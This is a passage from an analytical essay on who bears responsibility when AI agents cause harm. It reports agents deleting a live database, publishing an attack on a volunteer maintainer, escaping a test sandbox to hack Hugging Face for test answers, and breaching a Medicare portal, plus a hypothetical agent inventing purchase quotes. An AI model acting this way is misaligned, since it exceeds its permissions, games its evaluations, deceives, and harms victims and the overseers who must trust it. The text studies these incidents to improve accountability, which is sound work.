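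The weakness of holding employees responsible for an agent's misconduct, as Gaube and colleagues warn, is that they may have little control over the agent. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. That may well have been safer than having each employee approve commands, but it means the company decides how most of them supervise the agent. Someone other than the employee may also choose the model and set the targets.

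The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the person in this position a moral crumple zone. The person absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at doing this at high altitude.

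Suppose the heating firm puts the office manager in charge of the purchasing agent, which places 40 orders a month and invents a quote in 1% of them. A manager who catches 13.6% of the false quotes, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, has a 98% chance of approving at least one within a year. The chance is 91% for a manager who catches half of them and 38% for one who catches nine in ten. If the firm disciplines whoever approved the first false quote to come to light, it will often punish someone who was careful. It may also consider the matter settled and keep the same agent and savings target.

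Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people can oversee agents only if builders deliberately design ways for them to do so. It is based on research in a computational biology laboratory. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to step in before a small error grows. The summary also warns against treating oversight as a burden for individual users.

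The usual reply is that having nobody in charge of an agent may be worse, because everyone can assume that somebody else is watching it, and an outsider with a complaint has nobody to call. The retired engineer would be better off with the name of one person who could stop the purchasing agent within minutes than with a committee that met the following week. Elish's objection is strongest when the named person can only approve or reject what the agent proposes, and much weaker when that person can switch the agent off, restrict its access and refuse a target that encourages dishonesty.

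Mitchell and colleagues add that the firm should reward supervisors for careful checking rather than for the volume of work. They would also not give the job to anyone who benefits when the agent's output is approved, which rules out the office manager. A firm could check whether the supervisor really has the authority to stop an agent by looking at what happened the last time they did so during a busy week.

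## What happened to owners after agent incidents

Usage logs and interviews contain little about what owners do after an agent has caused serious harm. Four incidents from 2026 provide some evidence. In one, the owner was the main victim. In another, an agent attacked a volunteer's reputation. In the other two, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and a government website.

### PocketOS

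PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. That Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and he spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

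Crane blamed Cursor, which makes the coding agent, and Railway, which hosted the database. He had chosen a leading model and given it explicit safety rules. He contacted lawyers and advised other businesses to reconsider using Railway. The post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway restored the data about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane. It also gave customers 48 hours to undo any deletion, including one by an agent, as Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

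The clearest reputational sanction in this case therefore fell on Railway, one of the owner's suppliers, which made changes within days. But Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the improvements were already in development, so the publicity may only have sped them up. Crane had criticised Cursor just as publicly, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no similar response from Cursor or from Anthropic, which developed the model.

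It is less clear what Crane changed. He told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. He later showed his new setup to an interviewer from ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, but the company's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* gives no details of it.

The threat of a sanction would have added little, because Crane already had every reason to protect his own database and did not know that the access token the agent found could delete it. He wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens with narrower powers but had not made it obvious which to choose.

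News of the incident reached other owners. One customer in a discussion on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, had added an extra backup after reading Crane's post. That customer had not been sanctioned and apparently had not had an accident either.

### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent did this without its operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person.

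Nobody has publicly identified the operator. The Decoder reported that the operator came forward anonymously about a week later, apologised and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

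The operator therefore lost very little. MJ Rathbun's name is now notorious, but the operator can start another agent under a new name. Friedman and Resnick described this weakness of easily replaced pseudonyms. Shambaugh spent hours writing a public reply, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes a "tremendous cost to his privacy".

Public criticism had some effect. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to "act more professional" but then left it running for six days. The agent stopped posting on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. The operator may have felt guilty or feared exposure.

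The operator could also have prevented the attack with little effort. The agent's instructions told it not to back down, and the only restraints on this were general rules against being obnoxious and leaking private information. The dice experiments suggest that a specific ban would probably have worked better, such as a one-sentence rule against publishing anything about named people.

Shambaugh contrasts the operator with Ars Technica, a technology news site whose article on the attack attributed to him quotes that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article (404 Media, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*) and published a statement that drew more than 1,300 comments. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls this the system working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed their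 trust.

The comparison is informative because both wrongs involved AI and harmed the same man within about a week. But a news site has professional standards to meet as well as a reputation to protect, so the operator's anonymity may not explain the whole difference.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. It said it did not know which model the agent used. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted five days later that the agent was its own. OpenAI both owned the agent and developed the models it used.

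The company had been testing how well two models, one of them an unreleased research model, could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

OpenAI had the means to prevent the break-in. In a technical report published in August, it concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The report also describes two earlier warnings, in May and early July, when agents misused an internal system that later played a part in the break-in. The second incident caused an outage. Neither embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and whatever OpenAI did in response was not enough to prevent the break-in.

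OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to Chesterman (2026) in *They can book trips and manage work projects*. Its plan after the break-in includes stronger isolation of its test environments, regular security testing, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, and a process for a central team to respond to incidents. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of this it has done.

Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the clean-up, though it could have become the company's most determined critic. It was also unclear what a lawsuit would achieve. Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody was quite sure who would be liable for such a break-in. Stan added that Anthropic's models had also breached other organisations during testing.

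### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website a few weeks earlier, but the government did not find out until September. The best record is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

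OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

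OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Much of the anger was about the disclosure, which Albanese complained had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). He raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that by 29 September OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to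 prevent further attacks.

The Australian government had more power over OpenAI than most victims have over an owner. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described a possible police response and closer scrutiny of new data centres, which AI companies need. The retired engineer has no comparable power over the heating firm.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says one recommendation was to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences typically make a company guilty if it lacked reasonable procedures to stop people acting for it from breaking the law, so they resemble negligent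 supervision. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, and expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

If these rules pass, they will be the most lasting consequence of any of the four incidents. But they would apply to OpenAI's competitors too. A company that expects its misconduct to bring regulation on the whole industry can expect its rivals to share the burden, perhaps equally.

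### How the outcomes compare

| Incident | When outsiders learned whose agent it was | Who suffered | Known cost to the owner | Known response by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The next day | The owner and its customers | Two days without its data, and the work of rebuilding bookings | A new setup, without published details |
| matplotlib | Never by name | A volunteer | Almost none | Shut the agent down |
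| Hugging Face | Five days after the victim announced the break-in | Another company | Bad publicity and the clean-up | Promised better isolation and monitoring |
| Medicare portal | 83 days after the breach | A government agency | An investigation and political pressure | An apology and a task force |

None of the four incidents appears to have led to a fine, a court judgment or a publicly cancelled contract by early December 2026. Crane consulted lawyers, but recovering the data left him with much less to sue over.

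Tracing agents to their owners, the first of the four conditions, depended heavily on the owners coming forward. Crane and OpenAI announced that the agents were theirs, and the operator of MJ Rathbun came forward without giving a name. No outsider publicly identified the owner first in any of the cases. Hugging Face might have worked out whose agent had attacked it, but Services Australia had not noticed the breach in almost three months.

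The second condition, that the sanction harms the owner, is hard to confirm. PocketOS clearly suffered, but from the deletion, not from anyone's reaction to it. OpenAI may have lost customers or paid more for insurance without saying so. Its shares do not trade publicly, so economists cannot estimate its reputational loss from a fall in the share price.

OpenAI had the most control, since it had built the models and chosen to run them without their usual safeguards. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have rewritten the agent's instructions or read its posts before they appeared. Crane had less control than either, because part of the problem was how Railway had designed its service.

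All the owners responded in some way, but an owner who learns that an agent is dangerous has reasons to act even if nobody else finds out. OpenAI wouldn't want its test environment to fail again, and Crane wouldn't want to lose another database. The best evidence that outside pressure mattered is OpenAI's apology and Australian task force, which followed complaints from the prime minister. In its first email, OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter.

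### Why OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI admitted responsibility for both break-ins, and its technical report also described the two earlier episodes of misuse. This could mean that reputational pressure makes companies more open, or that OpenAI discloses because the sanctions are mild and would say less if they were harsher.

Both can be true, because a company can face one sanction for an incident and another for hiding it. Suppose it loses A if it discloses an incident. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the incident anyway with probability p, and it then loses A plus an extra amount B for the cover-up. Disclosing is cheaper if

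A < p(A + B), or p > A/(A + B).

If the sanction for the incident (A) is $10 million and the added sanction for covering it up (B) is $30 million, the company discloses when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. Doubling A raises that threshold to 40%, so the company hides more incidents, while doubling B lowers it to about 14%, so it hides fewer.

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is weak evidence of voluntary openness, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, so the chance of being found out was probably high. OpenAI's candour about its own earlier warnings is stronger evidence, since outsiders would have struggled to discover the episodes in May and early July.

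The Medicare disclosure is stronger evidence because the victim had noticed nothing. But by then OpenAI was under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and a leak about a second hidden break-in would have been very damaging. OpenAI also waited four weeks after recording the breach, then sent a technical email to a public inbox. It seems to have felt some pressure to disclose, but little to do so quickly or prominently. Australia's proposed reporting deadline would address that problem directly.

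A deadline does not address Arlen's concern that heavy liability discourages companies from looking for misconduct. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of runs. A company that has not looked has concealed nothing, so the extra sanction for a cover-up does not apply. With the figures above and a 25% chance of discovery, a company that never looks loses an average of $2.5 million per incident, while one that looks and reports loses the full $10 million. The company is better off not looking unless finding the problem is worth at least the $7.5 million difference.

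If Australia creates the new offence, it could therefore either offer a large discount to companies that find and report their own incidents or require companies to search their logs. With these figures, the discount would have to be at least 75% to make searching worthwhile on its own. A search requirement could be cheaper for the regulator to enforce, because it is easier to check whether a company searched than whether it reported everything it found.

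Customers and journalists could also discourage openness by treating the company with the most published incidents as the most dangerous. That company might have worse agents than its competitors, but it might also have searched more thoroughly or been more willing to publish what it found. Comparing companies fairly would require knowing how many runs each had reviewed and what it considered worth reporting.

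### Incidents that nobody hears about

These four incidents are well known partly because of who was involved. Crane's post reached millions of people, but a Railway customer with the user name johanstivenrengifo received no public replies to a post on the company's forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. The customer had asked Railway's own AI agent to look into a connection error, and the agent deleted a disk that held backups of a live database. The customer later marked the case as solved but did not say publicly whether the data was recovered.

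Shambaugh was an unusual victim too. He knew how such agents worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. He also had the time and skill to publish a reply on the day of the attack. Someone without these advantages might have lost a job offer over a similar post and never learned why.

Publicised incidents therefore make identification of the owner look more common than it is. Suppose agents cause 1,000 serious incidents a year, outsiders learn the owner's name in 100 of them, and newspapers cover ten of those. A researcher who studied only the ten would conclude that owners are always identified, when they are identified in only 10% of incidents. The owners in the news may also face harsher sanctions than most, since the coverage itself causes much of the damage to their reputations.

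The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because quiet sanctions may be more common than these cases suggest. An insurer that raises a premium or a supplier that stops offering credit seldom announces it publicly, and the heating firm's trouble with its supplier would never make the news.

Mandatory reporting could provide a more representative sample, especially if it covered businesses that use agents as well as the companies that develop them. A regulator could then follow up after a year and record which owners had changed anything. The reports would still omit incidents that owners hadn't found, such as any false quotes the heating firm missed.
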